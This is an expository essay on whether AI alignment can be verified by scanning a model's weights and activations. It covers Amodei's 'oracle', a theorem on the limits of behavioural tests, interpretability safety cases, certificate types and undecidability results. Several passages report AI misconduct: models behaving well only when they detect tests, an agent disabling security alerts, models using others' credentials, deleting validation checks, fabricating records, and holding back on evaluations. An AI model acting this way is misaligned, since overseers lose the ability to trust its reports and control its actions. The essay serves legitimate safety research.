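# Verifying a model's alignment by scanning its internals: the "oracle" idea

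## The proposal and the problem it answers

AI alignment is the task of building AI systems that pursue the aims their developers intend, even when nobody is watching. A developer who has trained a model to be honest still needs to check whether the training worked, and most developers do this by giving the model tasks and looking at the results. Some researchers try to check more directly, by examining the numbers inside the model and working out from them how it will behave. A perfect version of this method would be a device that inspects any model and correctly reports whether it is aligned and what it will do in every situation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described such a device in 2023 and called it an oracle.

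### Amodei's answer

In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, released on 8 August 2023, Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei what he would have to see inside a future model to be satisfied that it was aligned. Amodei replied that nobody knew enough yet to describe the end result, but that he could sketch the process. He said much of the difficulty was verifying alignment. Existing methods aligned models on the tasks of the time, but nobody knew whether a more powerful model, or the same model in a different situation, would still be aligned. An oracle that could scan the model and determine this would make the problem "much easier". He considered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, the closest thing to such an oracle, but "not anywhere near up to the task yet". He also expected that there would never be a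 guarantee.

Amodei did not define "oracle", but the word's meaning in computer science fits. There, an oracle is an imaginary attachment to a computer that answers every instance of some question in a single step. Theorists leave open how it works and ask what else would become easy if they had one. An oracle for alignment would make much else easy, because a developer could train a model by any method, however crude, then scan it and start again if it failed. Writers on AI safety sometimes use "oracle" to mean an AI system that only answers questions and takes no actions, but Amodei was not talking about such a system.

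### What there is to scan

A large language model is a neural network that calculates which token (a word or piece of a word) is likely to come next in a text. It turns each token in the text into a list of numbers, then transforms those lists through many layers of multiplication and addition. The last layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again.

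Two kinds of number matter for a scan. The *weights* are the multipliers in the network's calculations. A large model has billions of them, and they stay the same whatever the input. The *activations* are the intermediate results the network produces as it processes an input, so they differ from one input to the next. The weights are a little like the rates and rules of a tax code, and the activations are like the figures on one person's return.

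*Training* sets the weights. The training software shows the network a piece of text, compares the network's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every weight slightly to make the right token more probable. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later rounds, called fine-tuning, developers reinforce the kinds of answer they prefer. Most alignment methods belong to this stage. Nobody chooses any single weight by hand, so a developer can have every weight in a model and still not know what the model will do. Amodei told Patel that another drawback of fine-tuning is that it does not remove the knowledge and abilities that worry people, but only trains the model not to output them. He did not know whether this was a fatal flaw.

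Many current models also write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer or act. Each written token feeds into the next run of the calculation, so the text serves as working memory that people can read. But the network's computation between one token and the next happens in the activations and isn't written out. *Black-box* evidence comes from inputs and outputs alone, including written reasoning. *White-box* evidence also draws on weights or activations, and a scan in Amodei's sense has to be white-box.

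### A test that the model has not trained against

Amodei explained his hope to Patel by comparing it to the way machine learning developers test their models. Developers fit a model to a training set and then measure it on a separate test set, because a model can do well on examples it has seen without having learnt anything that carries over to new ones. In Amodei's comparison, all the alignment methods together form an extended training set. Developers can run tests within it, but they cannot tell from those tests whether the good behaviour will hold in situations unlike the ones they trained on. Interpretability would supply the extended test set. Amodei likened it to an X-ray, because it assesses the model without changing it, and he thought it the only method that could play this part even in principle. It might reveal what the model is capable of doing in situations that nobody has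 staged, as well as what it did in behavioural tests.

This only works while the test set stays separate, so Amodei wanted developers never to train a model to look good on the scan. Researchers can also spoil the scan more slowly by consulting it too often and adjusting their methods each time. The same thing happens with validation sets, the held-back data that machine-learning teams use to choose between versions of a model. Amodei considered this much less dangerous than training on the scan, because people make the adjustments by hand and no algorithm optimises against the scan.

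Patel doubted that small discoveries about a model's internals would ever add up to a judgment of the whole model. He said that if one economist studied restaurants, another tourism and a third bakeries, nobody would know at the end whether a recession was coming. Interpretability research in 2023 had explained things like how a small network does modular arithmetic, and Patel asked how such findings would show whether a model wants to kill people. Amodei answered that he did not hope to understand every detail. He wanted to check broad features, as a doctor does with an MRI: whether the model's internal state and plans differ greatly from how it presents itself, and whether an uncomfortable share of its computation goes into work that looks destructive or manipulative. He said brain scans can identify psychopaths with better than chance accuracy.

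That claim is much weaker than the one about the oracle. A scan that identifies dangerous models better than chance would be useful, but it would not tell a developer what a particular model will do in a given case. Amodei's reply to Patel also depends on an assumption he stated himself, that the model's internals are not organised to defeat the examiner. He suspected that this would roughly hold for models trained in the normal way up to just above human level, and said it should be checked.

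Patel then asked whether anything short of a mathematical proof would be enough. Amodei did not promise a proof, but he rejected the crudest empirical method, in which researchers collect scans of dangerous models and look for resemblances. In his view, the purpose of studying a network at its lowest level of detail is to learn the principles by which it works and draw broad conclusions from them. Conclusions reached this way would be better supported than a correlation, though still not proven.

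### A million clean trials

The obvious alternative to a scan is more testing, and a short calculation gives its reach. Suppose that a developer puts a model through *n* independent trials, drawn from the same mix of situations that the model will meet in use, and sees no failure at all. If the model fails with probability *p* on each occasion, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance has dropped to one in twenty:

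(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when *n* is large,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. For one million clean trials the bound is about three failures per million. Over a billion uses, a failure rate at that bound would bring about 3,000 failures.

The bound is an upper limit, and the true rate may be zero, but a million clean trials cannot reliably distinguish zero from two in a million. To lower the bound to one expected failure in a billion uses, the developer would need about three billion clean, independent trials. A thousand rewordings of one request provide much less information than a thousand separate requests. Whether 3,000 failures matter depends on the kind of failure. Clumsy sentences would do little harm in that number, but even one case of an agent switching off the monitoring of its own work may be too many.

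### When use differs from testing

All of this assumed that testing resembles use. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines what happens without that assumption, using a toy world where an agent must cross a ten-by-ten grid to a goal without stepping into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. In real use the guardrails are there only half the time, and the lava is just as deadly. One possible agent avoids lava everywhere, while another takes the safe path when guardrails are dense and a risky shortcut when they are sparse. Both take the safe path on the test layouts, and another million layouts of the same kind would not distinguish them. The bound of three in a million still holds for layouts with guardrails, but it doesn't apply to the others.

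The general result uses some notation. A history *h* records what the evaluator has shown the model and how the model has responded. A test procedure *E* can reach only a finite set of histories, H_E. A hypothesis θ is a complete account of how the model behaves across all histories, tested or not. It specifies a policy π_θ(a | h, z), which is the probability of action *a* given the history *h* and a cue *z*. The cue can be anything the model has access to that correlates with being tested, such as a regularity in the style of the prompts, even if it doesn't reveal the test outright.

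Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes behaviour only on the finite set H_E.
- The possible hypotheses include some whose policies depend on *z*.
- Two different hypotheses exist whose policies coincide on H_E and diverge elsewhere.

No behavioural test that uses *E* can therefore tell these two hypotheses apart. The probability of any test record is a product, step by step, of the chance that the evaluator presents a given observation and the chance that the model responds with a given action, averaged over the values of the cue. If the two policies agree at every point the tests can reach, these products are equal, and both hypotheses yield the same records with the same probabilities. No rule for reading the records can then do better than chance, however long the same tests run.

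The third assumption nearly contains the conclusion, and Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional, not as a universal impossibility. A developer with good grounds for thinking that training never produces such a two-faced policy could reject that assumption. The theorem's force therefore depends on whether real networks can behave this way. Santos-Grueiro showed that at least one can, by using ordinary supervised fine-tuning to make Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model from Meta, comply perfectly when the prompt contained explicit signs of an evaluation and diverge when the same intent came without them. The experiment doesn't show how often training produces such a model unintentionally. The theorem also doesn't require any intent to deceive, because a model that relies on some quirk of the test material and fails without it looks the same under test as one that behaves well strategically.

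How far behaviour can drift between testing and use depends on how much the cue gives away. Let *R* stand for the regime, testing or use, each with probability one half, and let *Z* now stand for everything the model can observe. The model's action depends on the regime only through *Z*, so the action cannot carry more information about the regime than *Z* does. From this Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

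V ≤ √(2 · I(Z; R)),

where I(Z; R) is the information that the observations carry about the regime, and *V* is the largest gap between testing and use in the probability of any kind of action. If the model has no clue at all, *V* is zero and the arithmetic of clean trials applies again. But small leaks count. Certainty about the regime is worth one bit, or about 0.69 in the natural units of the formula. A leak of 0.005, less than a hundredth of that, already permits a gap of ten percentage points.

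Evaluators can make tests harder to distinguish from real use, which lowers the bound but not to zero, or they can look for evidence other than behaviour. Santos-Grueiro concludes that verification would need information beyond inputs and outputs, possibly from the model's internal structure. The theorem is therefore a reason to want a scanner, but it does not show that one can work. Santos-Grueiro notes that nobody has yet established how to distinguish internal features that reflect robust alignment from those that reflect a shallow habit.

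### How OpenAI measures alignment

OpenAI, the company behind the GPT models, described its methods in a post that was online by early December 2026. Its goal, which it defines much as Amodei does, is to know how far one can trust a model to behave as intended in every situation it might encounter. OpenAI states that exhaustive testing is impossible. It relies on proxies, and the post describes three ways to collect them.

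One is the fixed evaluation, a set of tasks with defined criteria that OpenAI runs on each new generation of models. Those for GPT-6.2 check, among other things, whether agents get around explicit denials and whether models hide the obstacles that kept them from finishing a task. Such tests cover failures that somebody has already thought of, and a model may recognise them as tests. Recognising a test does not always make a model look better than it is. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often engaged in "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about what a test is meant to check) respected warnings *more* often in production than in comparable test cases. A developer therefore cannot correct for recognition by lowering every score. Models that scored better in testing still tended to do better in production, so the scores were still of some use for comparing models.

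OpenAI also watches models during training and in real work. In one case it disclosed, a user had told an agent not to send Slack messages, and the agent took this to cover security notifications and disabled the alerts. Evidence from real tasks is less artificial than evidence from tests, but OpenAI notes that rare failures may take a long time to appear, monitors can miss misbehaviour, and a safeguard that blocks an action also hides what the model would have done next. The company tries to combine the strengths of both methods by replaying real, de-identified conversations with a new model while another model simulates the tools' responses. Inconsistencies in those responses can again reveal that the setting is artificial.

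Using a model for real work can reveal failures that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. Even in limited internal use, the model failed in new ways that the company's pre-deployment evaluations had not caught, and OpenAI paused access to it.

OpenAI uses auditor agents to look for failures that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. These are AI systems with a large computing budget that alter a task, observe how the model being tested responds, and adapt their next attempt. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that got in their way, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. OpenAI wants this kind of auditing to become a core source of evidence for its safety cases, the structured arguments that a system is safe enough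 to use. It is probably the strongest of these methods because it actively searches for failures. In the theorem's terms, though, it tests more histories but still only a finite number, so an audit that finds nothing does not rule out failures in untested histories.

### Reasoning that stays unwritten

Until recently, a model's written reasoning partly solved this problem. When a model worked through its plans in plain words, readers could get some insight into why it acted, with little effort and without a scanner. This evidence becomes less useful as models become able to work out more without writing it down.

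A post from September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, reports an attempt to measure this ability in Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model. The testers gave Astra 37 sets of tasks and instructed it to answer at once, without writing down any reasoning. They expressed the result as a time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the model gets right half the time. Their rough estimate was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably 15 to 40 minutes. The figure for the earlier GPT-5.5 was 3.0 minutes. The median forecast in a previous study, which used data up to April 2026, was that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

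The Astra figure is uncertain. The model got at least 98% right on ten of the task sets, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve to, and the raw fit on the short-answer tasks came out at two and a half hours. The testers then added ten imaginary sets of tasks lasting from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes. One commenter objected to that assumption. According to the post, the typical horizon was only two to three minutes on the sets that could still distinguish between models. The plain scores are more reliable evidence. Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets, and on ARC-AGI-1, a collection of abstract visual puzzles, accuracy without written reasoning rose from 28% to 92%. The testers measured what the model can do without writing out its reasoning, not how much of its reasoning it leaves unwritten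 in ordinary work.

In the system card released with Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported significant rates of awareness of being tested and of reasoning about being graded, "not always verbalized". Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the model's successor, released in November 2026, voiced suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said that this makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict. Finding unspoken suspicion takes white-box tools, which connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes this figure from the system card but calls the card's wording confusing. The commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* notes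 that the card also reports stronger covert capabilities than in earlier models, though Anthropic did not consider them strong enough to change its judgement that the risk from misalignment is low.

These figures mean that an innocent-looking chain of thought from a 2026 model is weaker evidence that its reasoning is harmless than the same text from a model that could do little without writing. They don't measure what proportion of a model's reasoning is now unwritten.

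### The brain scan and its timetable

By April 2025 Amodei had turned his remark about the oracle into a programme. *The Urgency of Interpretability* traced many of the risks of AI to the opacity of the models. Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but Amodei compared a language model to a plant or a bacterial colony, because its makers set the conditions for growth and the exact structure that emerges is hard to predict or explain. He also gave his own version of the case against relying on behaviour to detect deceit. He compared it to trying to find terrorists by asking people whether they are terrorists. One may learn something from how they answer, but not enough.

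The essay's long-run aim is a "brain scan" for the most advanced models. Amodei describes it as a checkup with a high probability of identifying a wide range of problems, including tendencies to lie or seek power, weaknesses that jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model past its safeguards) could exploit, and the model's overall cognitive strengths and weaknesses. Developers would use it as doctors use an MRI, to diagnose, treat and then scan again. He expected such tests to become a key part of how companies decide whether to release their most capable models. This is more modest than the 2023 oracle, since it offers a high probability of finding a list of problems rather than certainty about every situation. Repeated scanning and treating is also in tension with his earlier warning about looking at the X-ray too often.

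Amodei was encouraged by an exercise in which one team at Anthropic planted a fault in a model and several other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. He acknowledged that much work remained. Researchers had found over 30 million features (patterns inside the network that stand for recognisable concepts) in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but he thought even a small model might contain a billion or more.

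The essay says Anthropic's goal was that by 2027 "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". Amodei also said he would bet strongly that within five to ten years of April 2025, so between 2030 and 2035, interpretability would be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. But he wrote that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could exist as soon as 2026 or 2027, and that deploying them in total ignorance of how they work would be "basically unacceptable". On these estimates, such systems could arrive three or more years before interpretability could reliably diagnose their problems. He called this a race, and argued for export controls on chips partly because even a one- or two-year lead over China might give interpretability the time it needs.

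## Stating what a scan would have to certify

Amodei's oracle would report both what a model will do in every situation and whether the model is aligned. The first is a prediction that events can prove right or wrong, while the second is a judgment that requires a standard for alignment as well as the facts. Anyone who builds a scanner has to decide which of these it should report, and in what exact words.

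### Forecast and verdict

A developer can have either without the other. Suppose a company runs a coding agent, a language model that works through programming tasks by itself. The agent receives tickets such as "fix the login bug", edits the code, runs the tests and puts the result on the live server. It holds two company credentials for this work, a password for the server and a key to the customer database.

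Now suppose a scan lets the company predict perfectly that whenever a test fails because it lacks realistic data, the agent will copy a thousand customer records to the test machine. The company still may not know whether the agent is aligned, because the engineering manager issued the key so that the agent could test its work properly, while the privacy officer assumed that customer records would never leave the database. Scanning the agent can't settle which of them sets the standard.

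Conversely, if a chess program picks every move from a correct list of legal moves, someone who reads its code can certify that it will never break the rules of chess, even though they may have no idea what it will play next. Similarly, a company might learn that its coding agent never misuses a credential without being able to predict any line of the code it will write.

A forecast that covered every situation would come close to settling the verdict, provided that somebody had already fixed the standard, but it would still leave motive open. One agent may leave the database alone because the company wants it to, and another because it expects the company to notice any tampering. A complete forecast would include what each agent does when the logging is broken, and the two might well behave differently then. If they behaved alike in every situation, including that one, the difference in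 motive would have no practical effect. Motive matters when the forecast is incomplete, because it gives some indication of what an agent will do in situations nobody has checked.

Deciding what a scan should certify is itself hard. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025), which draws lessons from cybersecurity, notes that theorems are attractive because, once proven, they hold even for an arbitrarily intelligent AI. But the theorems people most want concern quantities such as human intentions, which are difficult to formalise. Somebody also has to decide whose intentions count. A model that followed the wishes of a small group of operators would pass a test of obedience to them, but Amodei told Patel that such a group could use a very powerful model of this kind to take over the world.

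A company can avoid much of this difficulty by certifying something narrower than alignment. For the coding agent, it could define a bad action as using, copying or disclosing a credential in a way the ticket does not authorise, and attach a list of what each kind of ticket authorises.

### Three forms of certificate

Let *w* be the model's weights and *s* its scaffolding, the software around the model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and permissions. In a situation *x*, the model and scaffolding together produce behaviour *y*. Let B(x, y) be 1 if that behaviour is bad by the chosen standard, and 0 otherwise.

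A *universal* certificate rules out bad behaviour on every input in a set X:

B(x, y) = 0 for every x in X and every y that the system can produce in x.

For the coding agent, a universal certificate might read, "On any ticket of up to 1,000 tokens, with this copy of the code and these four tools, the agent never uses, copies or discloses a credential without authority." One leak on a ticket in X, the set of inputs covered, would refute the certificate, but a leak on a longer ticket would not. A developer can therefore make the certificate easier to obtain by shrinking X, but it then covers fewer of the inputs the agent will encounter.

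Testing cannot establish such a certificate except for very small sets. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible tickets of exactly 1,000 tokens, so the developer would have to reason about the weights instead. Whether a general method for such reasoning can exist is a question for the theory of computation. The word "can" in the certificate also causes a problem. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, however tiny, so software that draws tokens at random could in principle produce any text, including the password. Taken literally, the certificate would then be false of almost any language model. The developer has to fix a rule for choosing tokens, such as always taking the most probable one, or filter the model's output and certify the model and filter together.

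A *statistical* certificate limits how often bad behaviour occurs:

P(B(x, y) = 1) ≤ ε, when x comes from a stated distribution D.

The company might certify that, on tickets from the same mix as last quarter's, the agent misuses a credential on at most one in 100,000. About 300,000 independent tickets without a misuse would support this at the usual 95% confidence level. A single misuse in 100,000 tickets would not refute the certificate, because the chance of at least one can be as high as 63% even if the certificate is true. The chance of five or more would be below 0.4%, so five misuses would be strong evidence against it.

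This form suits developers' existing methods. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* describes work that gives up hard guarantees, estimates a bound on the probability of harm and acts conservatively on it. But the bound holds only for tickets drawn from D. If one ticket in a hundred is of a kind that never occurred last quarter, the model could fail on all of those without violating the certificate, and the limit on the overall failure rate rises about a thousandfold, to roughly 1%. The certificate also gives little protection against an attacker, who can find the one bad ticket in 100,000 and submit it every day. And at a thousand tickets a day, even a true certificate allows an average of three or four misuses a year.

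A *mechanism* certificate concerns what the network contains:

K(c) = 0 for every circuit c in the weights w,

where K(c) equals 1 if the circuit is of a named kind. (A circuit is a set of features or neurons together with the connections by which they produce a behaviour.) For the coding agent: "The weights contain no circuit that selects actions because they will mislead the people overseeing the agent about its use of credentials." To refute this, a researcher would have to exhibit such a circuit, ideally by showing that it is active when the agent conceals a misuse and that the concealment stops when the researcher switches it off. The agent need not have leaked anything in real use. Conversely, a leak does not refute the certificate if the agent simply pasted the password into a log by mistake.

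A mechanism certificate needs a complete inventory of circuits and a definition of K precise enough to apply to each of them. The definition is difficult because a model can represent deception without practising it. For example, a model needs some concept of deceit to summarise a crime novel. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (a 2026 copy of a 2024 study) reports features for deception and power seeking in Claude 3 Sonnet that influence the model's outputs. But it cautions that the mere existence of these features should not change anyone's view of how dangerous models are, and that a satisfactory analysis would probably involve the circuits they belong to.

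A universal certificate on X implies a statistical one with ε = 0 for any distribution confined to X. A mechanism certificate neither implies the others nor follows from them. An agent may contain a deceptive circuit that no ticket in X activates. An agent without such a circuit may still hand over the password because instructions hidden in a web page fooled it.

### What "every situation" includes

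For an agent, the *x* in these formulas is a whole history rather than a single prompt. The coding agent reads a ticket, opens a file, runs a command, reads the result and decides what to do next, perhaps two hundred times in one task. Each action changes what it sees afterwards. Even if only ten results were possible at each step, one ticket could lead to 10²⁰⁰ histories. Strangers write some of the text in these histories, such as the web pages the agent consults and the instructions for the software it installs, and some of those strangers may want the password.

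Many agents also keep notes from one task to the next, and a scan of the weights cannot reveal a note that the agent has not yet written. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) gives the example of a model that tries to evade its examiners by storing in its database a resolution to act aligned until something very weird happens and then reconsider everything. An examiner would have to inspect both the weights, which would contain the disposition to write such a note, and the database, which would contain the plan itself.

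When several agents work in the same system, their actions can combine to cause harm that no scan of one agent covers. Suppose one copy of the coding agent records the password in a log while debugging, which the company permits because the log is private. A second copy is then assigned a ticket to publish the logs for an outside contractor. Each copy acts within its ticket, but together they publish the password. Harm can also build up slowly within one agent's work. In a 2024 post on safety cases, Anthropic lists subtle software vulnerabilities and misleading summaries of experiments among the ways an AI could cause a bad outcome over many separate interactions. So a certificate that covers each action separately can be true even if the work as a whole does harm. The standard B has to apply to an agent's whole history, and to the agents' joint history when several share a system.

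The company could make the task easier by restricting the agent, though this would also make the agent less useful. If the agent had no web access, started each ticket with a fresh memory and could take at most twenty steps, it would encounter far fewer situations, and a certificate could cover a larger share of them.

### When a certificate lapses

A certificate applies to particular weights in particular scaffolding, and developers often change both. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) warns that when people download and modify a model's weights, its safety properties do not automatically transfer to the new version. It includes a checklist for developers to record whether they evaluated safety again after distillation (training one model on another's outputs), preference tuning or adding synthetic data. The checklist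 also covers whether they compared the result with the original model and tested for lost safety.

New scaffolding can matter as much as new weights. If the company gives the coding agent an email tool, the weights stay the same, but the agent can now send the password to anyone. The universal and statistical certificates lapse because they covered a system without email. The mechanism certificate remains true because it concerns only the weights, but it is less useful to the company now that an honest mistake can do more damage. A statistical certificate can lapse even when the system hasn't changed. If the company buys a competitor and its engineers start submitting tickets, last quarter's mix of tickets no longer represents the agent's work.

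A lapsed certificate may still be true of the new system, but the developer has to show that it is, either by repeating the scan or by proving that the change was too small to matter.

### Earlier attempts to state the target

Interpretability researchers have mostly aimed at something like the mechanism certificate. Chris Olah, who set the direction of Anthropic's interpretability research, explained why in an informal essay, *Interpretability Dreams* (2023). He starts from claims such as "a model will never lie". He points out that machine learning usually deals in averages over a distribution, while safety calls for claims about the worst case, including inputs unlike those in training. The task becomes slightly easier if only "deliberate" failures count, though he finds it very unclear how to define that word formally. He suggests finding a complete set of the network's features and using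 it to reason about everything the model might do, an idea he calls vague and highly speculative.

The idea, now known as *enumerative safety*, goes back to *Toy Models of Superposition*, which Olah and his colleagues published in 2022. With a complete list of a model's features, an examiner could make statements about all of them. It would be better to certify that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits than that none exists, because a model that represents the world will represent bad behaviour too. In the coding agent, deception features could be allowed to feed the circuit that recognises fraudulent emails, but not the one that decides what to do with the database key. A complete list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

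Superposition makes it hard to list a network's features. Networks seem to represent more features than they have neurons by spreading each feature over many shared neurons, so a list of neurons is not a list of features. "Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) describes three possible solutions. Developers could train models without superposition, which would probably make them perform much worse, extract the features from an ordinary model after training, or combine the two approaches. The paper also warns that an account that works only on a narrow range of inputs would be unlikely to support useful statements about safety.

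Researchers mainly pursued extraction, using sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that re-express a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list. They found millions of features but could not show that any list was complete. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that researchers at Google DeepMind announced in March 2025 that they were giving the technique lower priority. Neel Nanda, whose team there had spent most of 2024 on it, discussed a case study of how models behave when they recognise a test in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. He dismissed the ambition of near-complete understanding as useless and said that the team had succeeded by taking the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* also describes a field that has given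 up hope of one true technique.

Peng, Movva and colleagues think this reaction goes too far. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, they argue that the negative results concern how well sparse autoencoders act on concepts researchers already know, and that the technique is especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. If they are right, it still serves one purpose of enumerative safety, which is to search for unforeseen dangers. It does not serve the other purpose, ruling such dangers out, because finding some unknown features does not show that none remain.

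Hubinger's tech tree instead lists what examiners would have to be able to do, in eight levels, with the harder ones mostly depending on the easier ones. The main division is between best-case and worst-case claims. "This neuron detects cats" is a best-case claim, because the researcher may pick a neuron that is easy to understand. "No neuron detects cats" is a worst-case claim, and supporting it requires accounting for every neuron. Hubinger regards alignment as primarily a worst-case property, since developers need to know that no part of the model is dangerous. The levels also differ in whether the tools keep working after developers train a model against the tools' readings, and in whether they work on a deceptive model, meaning one that complies with its training in order to look aligned.

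Hubinger points out that an examiner whose tools are reliable only on non-deceptive models must know that a model is not deceptive before relying on them, which may be what the examiner wants to find out. He suggests looking for a precursor of deception, such as planning far ahead, and training the model so that the precursor never develops. This works only if deception requires the precursor. Hubinger notes that a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with future versions of itself and so act much like one with a long horizon. Even at the top level, where tools remain reliable under both training and deception, developers would still have to decide what standard a model should meet.

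In 2022, Hubinger judged progress on tools that survive training to be "essentially nonexistent", even for single components, and found little work on worst-case claims. He recommended auditing games, which researchers have since adopted. The planted-fault exercise that encouraged Amodei in 2025 was one. But a team that finds one planted fault has shown only that its tools can find that fault. Even the fourth level of the tree, the lowest that involves worst-case claims, requires reliable answers about any normally trained model that is not trying to evade the tools.

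### A safety case built on features

The early attempt closest to a usable certificate is a sketch based on interpretability, one of three that Roger Grosse wrote for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in 2024. The three sketches outline safety cases for models at ASL-4, a risk level that the company's policy had not yet defined, and they are hypothetical examples rather than commitments. In the interpretability sketch, developers can no longer rule out that their model is capable of causing a catastrophe or cheating on its tests. They want to show that it cannot sabotage the organisation or undermine oversight without setting off an alarm, or behave differently in testing and in use without getting caught.

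To build the alarm, the developers extract features from every layer of the model and pick out those related to deception, secret agendas or malign plans. A weaker model, which has shown no sign of being able to carry out sabotage, does much of the labelling. A feature of moderate concern, such as deception, triggers a warning to the user, and one of high concern, such as intent to carry out a harmful plan, ends the session. If high-concern features activate more than a handful of times, the developers withdraw the model and go back to a weaker one.

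To check whether a model holds back on tests, researchers run each test twice, telling the model once that it is being tested and once that it is in unmonitored real use. Both times, they adjust features related to truth inside the network so that the model treats what it was told as true. If the model scores much better when told it is in real use, it was probably holding back.

The developers then try their tools on three model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. In each one, the features of concern should activate whenever the model misbehaves and stay inactive in harmless situations, and switching those features off should stop the misbehaviour. As a last check, one team builds misaligned models and tries to get them past another team running the whole procedure.

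The resulting certificate is a statistical claim supported by evidence about mechanisms. Harmful reasoning must set off the alarm with high probability, but the developers do not have to show that the model contains no deceptive circuit. Grosse considers a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety "probably infeasible" and treats a bound on the probability of catastrophe as the ideal, but he leaves the numbers to future evidence.

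He also lists reasons the argument might fail. A feature for harmful intent will likely activate when a model writes about Voldemort, and in the coding agent it might well activate during routine work on a test for password theft. The danger may come from how features combine in circuits, so that no single feature reveals it. The extraction may miss the features that matter most. And a model's representations may shift during a long task until the catalogued features no longer detect its strategic reasoning, which would be a particular problem for an agent that works through hundreds of steps. Grosse concludes that none of the three sketches fully addresses the risk of sabotage.

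Anthropic later released a pilot report that it presented as roughly a full argument about the misalignment risks of its existing systems, and said it knew of no such document from any other leading developer. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes the work, which concerned Claude Opus 4. The 60-page report took six months and information from hundreds of people, and it sets out nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Working with real deployments revealed constraints that the hypothetical exercises had missed, and the usual division of a safety argument into capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for current models.

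## What no scanner can do, and what the theorems leave open

A universal certificate covers far more inputs than anyone could test, so a scanner has to analyze the weights to issue one. Several theorems in computer science limit what such analysis can achieve, but some of their assumptions don't fit the models that developers build.

### Rice's theorem

In the early 1950s the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program has a given behavioural property. The only exceptions are trivial properties, which every program has or none has. A property is behavioural if it depends only on what a program does with its inputs, not on how its code is written. "Never discloses the password" is a behavioural property, so no scanner can correctly determine for every program whether it will ever disclose the password.

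Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the theorem to AI. They assume there is a judge, a program that correctly marks any output as aligned or misaligned, and ask whether a scanner could determine if a model will always satisfy it. No scanner can do this for every model. The proof relies on Alan Turing's result that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If the password scanner existed, we could use it to determine whether any program Q stops, which would contradict Turing's result. We would write an agent that first runs Q to the end, doing nothing else, and then publishes the password. The agent would publish the password if and only if Q stops, so the scanner's answer about the agent would reveal whether Q stops.

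Rice's theorem covers only a program's behaviour. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that structural properties remain decidable, such as whether a program's description has at most 100 states. A mechanism certificate is therefore outside the theorem if it defines the forbidden circuit by its structure, but not if the definition depends on what the circuit would make the agent do.

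The theorem doesn't apply to a single language model, for a different reason. The model has a fixed set of weights stored at fixed precision, it can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and each pass through the network takes a fixed number of steps. If the developer also fixes the rule for choosing tokens and the maximum length of an answer, the model is in principle a finite table with one row for each possible input and its answer. A checker could eventually go through every row. Melo and colleagues count 2ᴸ rows for an input of L bits.

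An agent with unlimited external memory is not a finite table. Turing's model of a general computer is a small, fixed set of rules for reading and writing symbols on an endless tape. A language model can in principle supply the rules, and a growing collection of files can serve as the tape. Together they could run any program, including Q. Each call to the model still ends, but nothing limits the number of calls. Melo and colleagues point out that agents in general may loop forever even if the model they call always halts.

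No real agent has unlimited memory, but this makes little practical difference. Even a machine with one megabit of memory, a tiny fraction of what a phone has, can be in 2^1,000,000 states, a number with about 300,000 digits.

A coding agent also brings the problem back by writing and starting programs, because the consequences of starting a program are as hard to predict as the program itself. Limiting the agent to twenty steps does not help much if one of those steps launches a script with no time limit. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that, for sufficiently expressive systems, it is undecidable at runtime whether an action will cause harm.

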